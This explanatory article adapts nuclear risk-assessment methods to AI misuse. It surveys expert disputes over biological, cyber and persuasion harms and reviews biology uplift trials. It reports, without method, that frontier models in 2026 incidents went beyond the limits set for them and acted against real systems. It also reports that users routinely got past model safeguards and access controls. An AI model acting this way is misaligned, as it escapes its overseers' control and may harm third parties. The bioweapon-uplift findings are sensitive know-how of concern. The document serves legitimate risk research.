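# Estimating the risk of AI misuse when experts dispute how the harm would come about

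## Risk, uplift and three kinds of uncertainty

AI misuse risk assessment is the practice of estimating how likely people are to cause serious harm with the help of an AI system, and how serious that harm would be. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers assess harms that include biological attacks, cyber attacks and large-scale persuasion. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents by counting past ones, but an assessor who wants to know whether a chatbot makes a biological attack more likely has nothing comparable to count. The assessor has to reason step by step from access to the model to the harm. Experts disagree about the numbers for those steps and about what the steps are, and the second disagreement is harder to include in a risk estimate.

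Nuclear engineers faced the same problem earlier. They have spent about half a century estimating the probability of reactor accidents that have mostly never happened, and their vocabulary is the most fully developed available.

### What "risk" means

Much of that vocabulary goes back to two consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who define risk as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each full answer is a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*): a scenario, its probability and the damage it does. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

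R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The set can also be drawn as a curve that gives, for any level of damage, the probability of at least that much. To build it, we order the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst. Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it reduces this curve to one number. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of a single death have the same product, but nobody would treat them as the same risk. Paté-Cornell still cites Kaplan and Garrick's definition when she describes quantitative risk analysis.

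Two further points from the paper matter for AI. First, each scenario on the list is a category. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes in many places, and the analyst decides how finely to divide it. Kaplan and Garrick also add a residual category for scenarios nobody has listed. Second, risk is relative to what the observer knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles doesn't know there is a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would say that reaching in for the post isn't risky, while people who know about the snake would say it is. Two assessors can therefore report different risks for the same AI system without either having made a mistake in arithmetic.

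### The terms for AI misuse

In an AI assessment, the scenario is usually a *threat model*, a stated combination of attacker, method and target, such as a small group without specialist training attempting a biological attack on a city. The *causal pathway* is the chain of events by which access to an AI system would lead to harm. In general terms, someone has to want to do the harm, get useful help from the system, turn that help into a working capability, and use it without being stopped.

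*Baseline risk* is the risk estimated for the same scenario without the AI system. Some people would still attempt attacks using search engines and textbooks, and a few might succeed. An assessment that leaves out baseline risk wrongly attributes this harm to the AI system. Kaplan and Garrick make a related point in reply to critics of nuclear power, arguing that the alternatives to building reactors also carry risks that need the same analysis.

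*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had, such as the internet. Uplift on a task doesn't necessarily increase risk, though it is easy to assume that it does. Suppose an AI system halves the time people need to find and understand the published papers on some subject. That is uplift, but it adds to the risk only if difficulty with the papers was stopping someone from causing harm, and assessors need to know the causal pathway to tell whether it was. If they have the pathway wrong, they can measure uplift very precisely on a task that doesn't affect the risk.

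### Chance, and not knowing

People use "uncertainty" for two different things, which Kaplan and Garrick separate with the example of a lottery basket. The basket holds a thousand numbered coupons, and someone draws one blindfolded. Over many draws, a coupon numbered 632 or less will come up 63.2 per cent of the time. Kaplan and Garrick call this a *frequency*, a fact about what happens in repeated trials. They use *probability* for a measure of a state of knowledge, such as a person's confidence about the next draw or about a horse race that will take place only once. They calibrate probability against the basket, so giving a horse a probability of 0.632 means being as confident that it will win as that the next coupon drawn will be numbered 632 or less.

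Reactor analysts use the same distinction. Lecture slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) illustrate it with a safety relief valve. The number of times a particular valve works before it fails is a matter of chance, but an engineer could learn more about its true failure rate. Chance variation is called *aleatory* uncertainty, and lack of knowledge is called *epistemic* uncertainty. More study reduces only epistemic uncertainty. In a misuse scenario, whether a particular attacker loses their nerve is a matter of chance, at least from the assessor's perspective, while the share of such attackers who do is a fact the assessor may not know.

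The line between randomness and lack of knowledge is partly a convention. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, point to ecologists who classify randomness as lack of knowledge, on the grounds that a process only looks random to someone without full information about it. The distinction is still useful to a risk assessor. A probabilistic model of a reactor already includes chance, since it consists of events that may or may not occur, but it does not automatically include uncertainty about the model itself.

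### Three ways of not knowing

The NRC's main document on that doubt, known as NUREG-1855, is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, in which Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) divide lack of knowledge into three types. (A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment, the standard kind of reactor risk model.) Bensi and colleagues trace this division to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s.

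*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the value of a quantity inside an agreed model. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) uses the frequency of very large earthquakes as its example. Such earthquakes are rare, so there is little data on them. Instead of a single figure, the analyst uses a probability distribution over possible frequencies and carries it through the calculation. The methods for this are well established, and most of the software does it routinely.

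*Model uncertainty* is doubt about which model is right. Drouin and colleagues reserve the term for cases where several approaches are available, "none of which is clearly more correct than another", and where the choice affects the assessment. The NRC course illustrates it with MELCOR and MAAP, two computer codes that predict how a reactor core melts. They differ in basic assumptions, such as how far solid debris can block a flow path. Both match existing experiments well, and little data exists to settle their differences, but they can predict different temperatures and amounts of hydrogen. *Structural uncertainty* is a less confusing name where "model" already means the AI system.

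*Completeness uncertainty* is doubt about what the model leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate, for example because a plant has no earthquake analysis yet or because nobody knows how to represent the effects of ageing or bad management. Others are things no one has thought of. The course's example is the Davis-Besse plant, where long exposure to concentrated boric acid had severely damaged the head of the reactor vessel. Analysts can miss a way for steel to corrode if they have not identified all the conditions the steel will be exposed to. For known gaps, Drouin and colleagues recommend either extending the model or using a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing part is small. Calculation can't help with unknown gaps, so for those they rely on safety margins.

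Drouin and colleagues concede that the boundary between parameter and model uncertainty is imprecise, since a small change in a parameter can amount to a small change in the form of the model. The distinction is still worth keeping because, as Bensi and colleagues note, parameter uncertainty is generally conditional on a specific model. The range around a number shows how far the answer might move if the model is right.

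### One pump or two

Drouin and colleagues give the simplest example in passing. Engineers are unsure whether a safety system needs one pump or two to do its job in some accident scenario. This uncertainty affects the *fault tree*, the diagram that analysts use to work out how a system can fail. The tree has the system's failure at the top and component failures underneath, connected by logical gates. If one of the two pumps is enough, pump failures bring the system down only when pump A *and* pump B fail, but if both are needed, the system fails when A *or* B fails.

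Drouin and colleagues attach no numbers to this. *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, a conference paper by El-Shanawany on a related problem, gives illustrative figures for a two-pump system that keep the arithmetic short. The chance that a single pump fails to start, *p*, is 1 in 1,000 demands, with a range (5th to 95th percentile) of about 0.46 to 1.8 per 1,000. The chance that a common fault disables both pumps at once, *c*, is 1 in 10,000 demands, with a range of about 0.12 to 3.1 per 10,000. The ranges in the table come from setting both inputs to their low ends and then both to their high ends, so they err on the wide side.

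| What the plant needs | Chance of failure | Failures per 10,000 demands | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pump of the two | p² + c | 1.0 | 0.13 to 3.1 |
| Both pumps | 2p + c (very nearly) | 21 | 9.3 to 40 |

The ranges do not overlap. An analyst who assumed that one pump was enough would report a range that reached at most about 3 failures per 10,000 demands, even after treating every parameter with care. If that assumption is wrong, the figure is about 21 per 10,000.

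Drawing a wider range to be safe would misrepresent what is uncertain. With the one-pump tree and the common fault held fixed, the estimate would reach 21 only if each pump failed in about 4.5 per cent of demands, some forty-five times the assumed rate. Nobody believes the pumps are that unreliable. The actual doubt is about how much flow the reactor needs, and a wider range would hide it. Readers would ask for more pump tests, when they need an analysis of the required flow to settle the matter.

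Averaging also hides the doubt. In the workshop slides *Incorporating Success Criteria Uncertainty Into PSA*, El-Shanawany (2012) suggests replacing the single "correct" fault tree with a distribution over possible trees, and shows one example with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. With those weights applied here, the larger one to the one-pump tree, the average is 2.0 failures per 10,000 demands. That number may be good enough for some decisions, but it is well within the one-pump range, so a reader who saw only the average would not know there was a second tree.

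El-Shanawany's conference paper reports that earlier studies of auxiliary feedwater pumps found model uncertainty to be orders of magnitude larger than parameter uncertainty. Here, model uncertainty means doubt about success criteria (what the system must achieve, as in the pump example), and parameter uncertainty means statistical doubt about failure rates. But El-Shanawany gives no figures, and one of the two studies cited may not support the claim. That study is an article by Reinert and Apostolakis, *Including model uncertainty in risk-informed decision-making*, which has the same title as Reinert's 2005 master's thesis, supervised by Apostolakis. Reinert states in the thesis that the method does not suit uncertainties that change the structure of the model, "such as success criteria". If the article uses the same method, the claim rests on the other study, a 2002 conference paper by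 Knudsen and Curtis. Either way, the finding doesn't support a general rule about how much larger structural doubt is, because it concerns one type of component in a setting where a switch between "and" and "or" makes a large gap unsurprising.

Reinert took a change to a plant's licence that a regulator had considered and looked for events in the risk model where doubt about the modelling might reverse the decision. He found twenty important events, four of which the literature had marked as having significant model uncertainty. For three of those four, the true probability would have had to be between a hundred and ten thousand times the assumed one to affect the decision. So an assessor can be quite unsure of a model and still be fairly sure what to do. However, the test covered only doubts that act through the probability of a single event, which excludes doubts like the one in the pump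 example.

Reactor risk analysts usually handle uncertainty about a model by choosing one approach and checking how much the result changes under other assumptions. Where they can, they use what Drouin and colleagues call a consensus model, which has a published, peer-reviewed basis and is widely adopted in the relevant community. They then do not need to address the uncertainty, but this only works when the experts agree.

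Experts on AI misuse often disagree about how the harm would come about. One may think that a determined novice with good enough instructions can do the work, and another that the novice also needs hands-on skill that instructions do not convey. An AI system that gives better instructions removes the main obstacle in the first expert's view, but only one of two in the second's. If asked for the probability that the attacker succeeds, the first might say 10 per cent and the second 0.1 per cent, to use invented figures. Reporting only the range "0.1 to 10 per cent" makes these look like two opinions about one uncertain quantity and hides the fact that the experts were describing different routes to the harm.

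## What experts dispute about how AI could add to harm

Each of these positions has supporters among biosecurity researchers. Others think the main obstacle is getting materials without attracting attention, or that attacks are rare because hardly anyone wants to carry one out. Evidence that might settle the dispute is hard to get. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that those who know most about malicious actors and where they get stuck keep that knowledge confidential. Direct tests are also often ruled out because the weapons are so dangerous. Experts have similar disputes about cyber attacks and persuasion, although they have plenty of past cases to study in those fields.

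### Whether text can teach laboratory work

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the idea that building biological weapons requires *tacit knowledge*, meaning hands-on skill that instructions do not fully convey. Writing for RAND, a nonprofit US policy research institute, they criticize existing safety assessments for relying on this idea. They break the work into elements, such as acquiring materials and performing technical procedures, and ask whether a language model could describe each one in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and report that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus in the laboratory.

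Brent and McKelvey's historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who taught himself to make explosives without scientific training, mostly from what he found online. Turner (2026), summarizing their paper in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, stresses that Breivik did more than follow recipes. His notes show him choosing between alternatives and working through one unexpected problem after another. Brent and McKelvey assert that his chemistry was more complex than the manipulations people use in work with animal viruses. The case shows that a motivated person can learn difficult technical work from text, but not how often that happens, because they chose Breivik for having succeeded and nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up.

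In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, draws on programmes that struggled. In the Soviet programme, a plant in Kazakhstan had to produce a weapon that an institute had designed. The plant had extensive protocols and samples but still needed five years. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took three additional years of testing.

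Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that the missing knowledge was spread across individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have manual habits that they may not be aware of. A team has knowledge that no member has alone, and loses it when the team breaks up. Organisations have ways of working that help or hinder learning. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, makes a related argument about muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire from mentors at the bench. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a beginner can't tell when a chatbot's advice is wrong, and that even correct advice needs adjusting to the water, reagents and equipment at hand.

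Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also anticipates Brent and McKelvey's method, saying that analysts get round the barrier by defining tacit knowledge as laboratory tips that someone could write down. The dispute is partly about a word, since Brent and McKelvey no longer call a skill tacit once someone has put it into words, but it also affects measurement. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) count troubleshooting an experiment as a type of tacit knowledge that their questions can test. On Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, multiple-choice questions cannot test the tacit knowledge that people are stopped by lacking.

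SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, published the most direct reply in October 2026. In Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, the SecureBio scientists sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a whole procedure in order | Weeks to months |
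| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to other equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are a serious barrier to novices, but claim that the simplest route to misuse doesn't need them. As evidence that the other skills are easy to learn, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an annual genetic engineering competition. But most of those people learned with teachers, working equipment and colleagues, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says a lone attacker lacks. The amateurs whom Jia and colleagues describe working at home are closer to the case in dispute. The large numbers may be better evidence that a great many people already have basic laboratory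 skills, so an attacker need not be a novice.

Much of the disagreement arises because experts assume different things about what the attacker is trying to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers a weapons programme and argues that a biological agent is not yet a weapon. Someone still has to produce it in quantity, keep it stable and find a way to spread it, and each stage needs different skills. Jia and colleagues write about non-experts who complete laboratory procedures, so both could be right about their own threat model.

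Experts disagree about how much better models would help novices in the laboratory. In 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices either chatbots or the internet alone for a set of laboratory tasks, and overall success did not differ significantly between the groups. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes two readings of that result. Some people took it as confirmation that tacit knowledge is the barrier, in which case better advice should change little for beginners. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough, in which case newer ones should help more. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had often given wrong advice on a step that participants could do entirely at a computer, so a lack of manual skill can't explain those failures. The same participants might still have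 failed later, at the bench, even with perfect advice.

Automation could change the argument about tacit knowledge, because novices would not have to do the laboratory work themselves. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) thinks that such laboratories can reduce the practical skill their users need, but he notes that people built this one, prepared its reagents and dealt with some of its breakdowns. The people who ran the laboratory still needed tacit knowledge, even though the person typing the request did not. Turner adds that the experiments do not show that novices could do dangerous work this way.

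### Materials, secrecy and the wish to do harm

Knowledge of either kind may not be the main obstacle. Li and colleagues report a common objection to tests like theirs, that the "true" bottleneck is getting reagents and equipment. They reply that automation, outsourcing and amateur laboratories may ease this bottleneck, that some knowledge helps people get around equipment shortages, and that more knowledge can raise the expected damage even while other obstacles remain. The last reply holds only if people sometimes overcome those other obstacles.

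Secrecy makes the other obstacles worse. A covert programme has to limit who talks to whom, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that this stops its members from learning from one another. Export controls force it to buy from scattered suppliers, so parts may not fit together and staff must do more research to make them work. She says the mere prospect of an inspection or a police visit could lead programmes in Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to stop work, move equipment and perhaps destroy some of their stock. A chatbot could conceivably help a programme plan around these problems, but laboratory tests of novices don't measure that kind of help.

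A different sort of explanation is that intent is rare. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop on biological threats that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory held in March 2026. Participants thought that some large terrorist groups could probably develop biological weapons, but that almost none want to. Terrorists with political aims want attacks that are dramatic and easy to attribute, while a disease outbreak may not look like an attack at first. The exceptions are apocalyptic groups, which may want mass death for its own sake, but these are few, and the participants judged them too small to have the resources.

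The workshop did not settle on one account of why biological attacks are so rare. Its summary says that their near absence has "no good explanation" and that technical barriers "seem low". The session on terrorism, however, concluded that making a usable weapon would probably remain too hard for individuals and small apocalyptic groups, even with AI. If the barriers are low, attacks must be rare almost entirely because few people want to carry them out, but if the barriers are high for those few, lack of capability explains a good part of the rarity.

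The rarity of intent is reassuring if AI helps everyone about equally, since most of the people it helps have no wish to hurt anyone. But if the workshop is right that the groups with the strongest intent lack the means, an AI system that gave them the means would raise the risk by much more than its average uplift suggests. Intent may also change. A RAND report of August 2026 lists motivation among the barriers that AI might lower, alongside technical and operational ones, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026).

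If a lack of intent limits biological attacks, the number of attempts should stay roughly the same as models improve, and capable groups should keep choosing other weapons. If a lack of capability limits them, attempts should become more common. Biological attacks are so rare that it could take many years to tell which is happening.

### Novices, trained scientists or states

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, brought together more than fifty experts, who described two ways AI might add to biological risk. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), some emphasised that general chatbots make knowledge and troubleshooting available to many more people, while others focused on specialised biological design tools, which may extend what skilled people can attempt.

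The argument for worrying about novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a million would cause a deadly outbreak if they could. There would be 300 such people among 300 million without training, and 0.2 among 200,000 with biology doctorates. The experts would produce as many expected successes as the novices only if each expert were 1,500 times as likely to succeed. If a novice with a chatbot has one chance in 100,000, an expert would need a chance of 1.5 per cent. Which group poses the greater risk therefore depends on the dispute about tacit knowledge. The calculation also assumes that intent is equally common in both groups, which the few known cases give some reason to doubt. People with graduate degrees led Aum Shinrikyo's biological work, and the FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters in the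 United States.

Some people go further and argue that novice uplift is the wrong thing to measure. A trained scientist knows what to ask, recognises a bad answer and may lack only one or two pieces of a project, so a model should be able to help trained people well before it can help a beginner complete the whole project. On this view, an assessor who waits for novices to succeed in a trial will recognise the risk very late. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is generally sceptical about AI uplift, but she also thinks experts are better placed than novices to interpret a model's output, although they would still have to check it by experiment. The argument doesn't show that this help adds to the risk, because an expert who could have managed without AI is already part of the baseline. The people to worry about most may be those who have some training but lack a specific piece of knowledge or skill.

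An earlier version of *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) criticises existing tests for missing uplift to both novices and skilled people. The gap between these groups may also be narrowing. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that the seven AI agents it tested could carry out initial interactions with specialised biological software. An agent that operates expert tools for a user could help people who cannot use those tools themselves cause some of the more severe harm that would otherwise require expertise.

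Some of the evidence about states comes from Anthropic. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the company disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic took these cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern do significant work with both peaceful and military uses and routinely get past its access controls, not as a sign that its models were already helping someone towards an imminent attack. A company sees only its own users and may struggle to tell what a sophisticated user intends, so an assessor can't use these cases to estimate what share of the risk comes from states.

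In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026), two analysts with long experience of US weapons policy, argue that hypothetical AI scenarios draw attention away from weapons that states already have. They accept that the worry about AI may be valid, but want a proper threat assessment to support it before it takes priority over existing threats. Their argument is about priorities and does not settle how much AI would add to a state programme.

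Which safeguards are worth having depends partly on who the attacker is. In the RAND report, analysts suggest that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker with little training, while a state has to be deterred. A chatbot's refusals would then matter a good deal against individuals but much less against governments. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI is advancing fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

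Which account dominates may depend on which experts are asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed 111 people, most of whom work or have worked for the US government. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70 per cent of them thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of bioweapon development, or will within two or three years, and that they saw the chief threat in help to less-skilled actors and states. A speaker in the Institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found more agreement among these respondents than in conversations with people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Either group might be the better judge, since the survey respondents know more about attackers and the biology specialists know more about experiments.

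### Cyber attacks: skill, numbers or targets

Developers often test a model's cyber abilities by counting how many hacking problems it solves. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) object that this score doesn't measure whether attackers would adopt the model or how much damage they could do with it. They applied a broader framework to chatbots that assist attackers. The models usually complied with requests and were moderately accurate, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate because the help gave attackers limited practical advantage. They want assessments to include economic measures and more realistic models of how attackers behave.

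*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) helps clarify this criticism by separating whether a system can do a harmful task at all, how well it does the task compared with other methods, and whether people use it for that purpose. A hacking score is evidence about the first two. The third is harder to study because attackers try to hide what they do.

The criticism has held up better than the rating of "moderate". The Institute for Security and Technology describes several incidents in July and August 2026 in which frontier models went beyond the limits set for them and acted against real systems. It concludes that AI can hack autonomously from start to finish. The limited advantage that Lukošiūtė and Swanda found for attackers using an AI assistant doesn't carry over to agents, which can do much of the attacker's work. Several of the incidents arose during evaluations, though, so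 they are better evidence of what models can do than of what criminals choose to do with them.

Experts give different accounts of how AI would add to harm from cyberattacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2024), in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, judged that AI lowers the barrier for novice criminals and hackers for hire. It also expected more attacks, which could happen without anyone becoming more skilled, because existing groups would get through more work. Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, focused on how AI could change which targets are worth attacking. Attackers have tended to look for flaws in software with millions of users, because finding a flaw takes expensive human effort. If a model makes the search cheap, programs with only thousands of users become worth attacking, and attackers can tailor attacks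 to each victim.

Each account implies different evidence. If AI makes novices more skilled, groups should start using more advanced methods than they ever have before. A rise in the number of attacks, by contrast, could consist entirely of familiar ones. If Carlini and colleagues are right, victims should start to include small organisations and obscure products that attackers previously didn't bother with. A test made of very hard hacking problems mainly measures skill, so a model could do badly on it and still make simple attacks far cheaper.

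Defenders have AI too. The institute's respondents were optimistic about AI-enabled defence but expected attackers to benefit first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a reason why both could be true. In their models, extra investment on both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. A simplified version shows why. Suppose attacker and defender each find any given software flaw with probability *q*, independently of each other, and the defender repairs every flaw they find. The attacker can use a flaw only if they find it and the defender doesn't:

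P(usable flaw) = q(1 − q)

This is 0.09 when *q* is 0.1, rises to 0.25 when *q* is 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 when *q* is 0.9. As search tools improve for everyone, the risk therefore rises before it falls. The weak point is the assumption about repairs. Many organisations are slow to update their software and some old equipment never gets updates, so for them the risk may not fall.

### Persuasion: opinions, volume or trust

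The institute's respondents ranked automated disinformation second among AI threats to US national security. Researchers disagree about how it would affect people. The most obvious worry is that AI will change people's opinions by arguing well or by tailoring its arguments to each reader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that conversations with chatbots can shift political attitudes, and that training and prompting methods mattered more than personalisation.

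Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) raised a different worry in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, arguing that language models could make propaganda cheaper to produce, bring in new actors and let campaigns vary their wording, which would make them harder to spot than campaigns that repeat the same text. This could matter even if no single message were more convincing than one a person wrote.

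In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) think that worries about the volume, quality and personalisation of AI-generated misinformation are overblown. They argue that false content is already plentiful and that demand limits how much of it people consume. Most people see little, and those who see a lot tend to seek it out, so producing more need not mean that anyone reads more. They point out that propagandists could already make convincing fakes but often don't bother, since a real photograph with a false caption will do. They also note that there is little evidence that targeted messages work much better than generic ones, and that a tailored message still has to reach its target.

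If demand, rather than supply, limits how much false content people consume, the amount of AI-made falsehood could grow enormously while consumption barely rises. This argument is strongest for posts and articles, which compete for attention with everything else online. It is less convincing for chatbots, because someone who asks a chatbot about an election is already looking for information, and a slanted answer does not have to compete for their attention.

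Loss of trust could do harm even if nobody believed a fake. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) describe a "liar's dividend", in which someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. They note that this excuse becomes more credible as the public learns more about fakes, so warning people about AI deception could make them harder to fool but also make false denials more believable. An experiment that measures only whether people believe false material would miss this harm, because it would appear as people refusing to believe true material.

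## Uplift trials in biology

Experiments in biology also measure only the part of the causal pathway that researchers include. The main kind is the uplift trial, which compares people who have an AI system with people who don't. Nobody can safely run the whole pathway, so researchers pick one stage, such as planning or laboratory work, and use a harmless task that resembles it.

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in some threat model, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group may use the internet but no chatbots, and its results approximate the baseline. The other group gets the internet and one or more AI models, often with some safeguards removed because a determined attacker might get past them. Everyone attempts the same task. Ideally, the assessors don't know which group each participant was in. The difference between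 the groups' success rates is the uplift on that task.

A real attacker without the newest model might still have a knowledgeable friend or an older chatbot. If the control group has neither, the trial overstates what the new model adds.

A difference between small groups can also be due to chance. Researchers usually report a P value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the AI system had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when that probability is below 0.05. A trial's *power* is its chance of producing a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. When power is low, the lack of a significant result is only weak evidence that the AI system doesn't help.

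### Plans and answers on a screen

Early trials tested whether AI models improve planning for a biological attack on paper, and assumed that someone could carry the plan out. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had people plan an imaginary attack with or without a chatbot, and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. Scores were slightly lower with one of the two models tested and slightly higher with the other. Participants used public versions, which sometimes refused to help. In OpenAI's 2024 study, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students did written tasks about creating a biological threat, with or without a research version of GPT-4 that had fewer safeguards. Accuracy was higher with the model by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was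 significant.

Scale AI and SecureBio later ran a much longer computer-based trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the short questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI so that each served as their own comparison. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did the longer tasks, usually one each. Participants with AI could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and check one against another.

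In the study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was about 5 per cent for controls and just over 17 per cent for novices with AI, roughly three and a half times as high. This is a large effect, although the novices with AI got most answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that these novices were 4.16 times more accurate than controls, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and they rise faster than accuracy does.

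Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, experts 22 per cent and novices without AI 5 per cent. The comparison is limited because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI or ask colleagues.

AI gave no measurable help on one of the eight sets, a virology design problem on which the controls scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53 per cent. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left participants only to read the relevant literature, not search for it, which would suggest that much of the uplift on the other sets came from finding information. But they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence.

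Models alone often did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 per cent and novices with AI scored 25 per cent. The information a model can provide therefore differs from what a particular user can get out of it, and users may well get more as they become used to the tools. Safeguards made little difference, since nearly 90 per cent of the AI group gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

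In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit technical knowledge as well as the barrier of expertise. Their results don't show this, because every task was done on a computer. The trial tests whether a novice can obtain and use specialised information, on the assumption that the laboratory work can be done. Zhang and colleagues call the step to physical laboratories an "urgent open question".

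Developers run trials too, mostly on written protocols. Anthropic found notable uplift among novices in its early trials, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues criticise such studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic has since recruited trained biologists. In its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, participants with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction exercise when they had access to the model. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic describes a trial with 33 such biologists. They averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without, though even the best plans were not fully workable. These trials partly answer the complaint that novices are the wrong people to test. They also require a weaker assumption about participants' lab skills, because people with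 doctorates in biology can probably do more of the bench work that a written plan calls for.

### Novices at the bench

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few public trials to include that bench work. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience to do a routine three-day job, getting bacteria to make a particular protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and ChatGPT, which OpenAI provided. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it.

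Chance could easily produce that gap. If ChatGPT made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded in either group, a random split would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26 per cent of the time. After second attempts, the ChatGPT group was ahead by one person.

How the model's help went wrong may be the more useful finding. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, describes an early version of the set-up in which ChatGPT could take in video and sound. The model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to another model reduced the problem. A written test could easily miss this kind of error, because the instruction sounds plausible to anyone who can't see the machine. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers should focus more on how a model helps or misleads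 people than on formal significance tests, and should base their measures of success on an explicit threat model.

The pilot tested whether novices could follow instructions to complete a short piece of laboratory work. It assumed that they could get the materials and that someone who can manage three days of routine work could also manage longer, harder work.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site ran a much larger and longer trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its 153 participants, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, about 156 hours in all. They worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus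 from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

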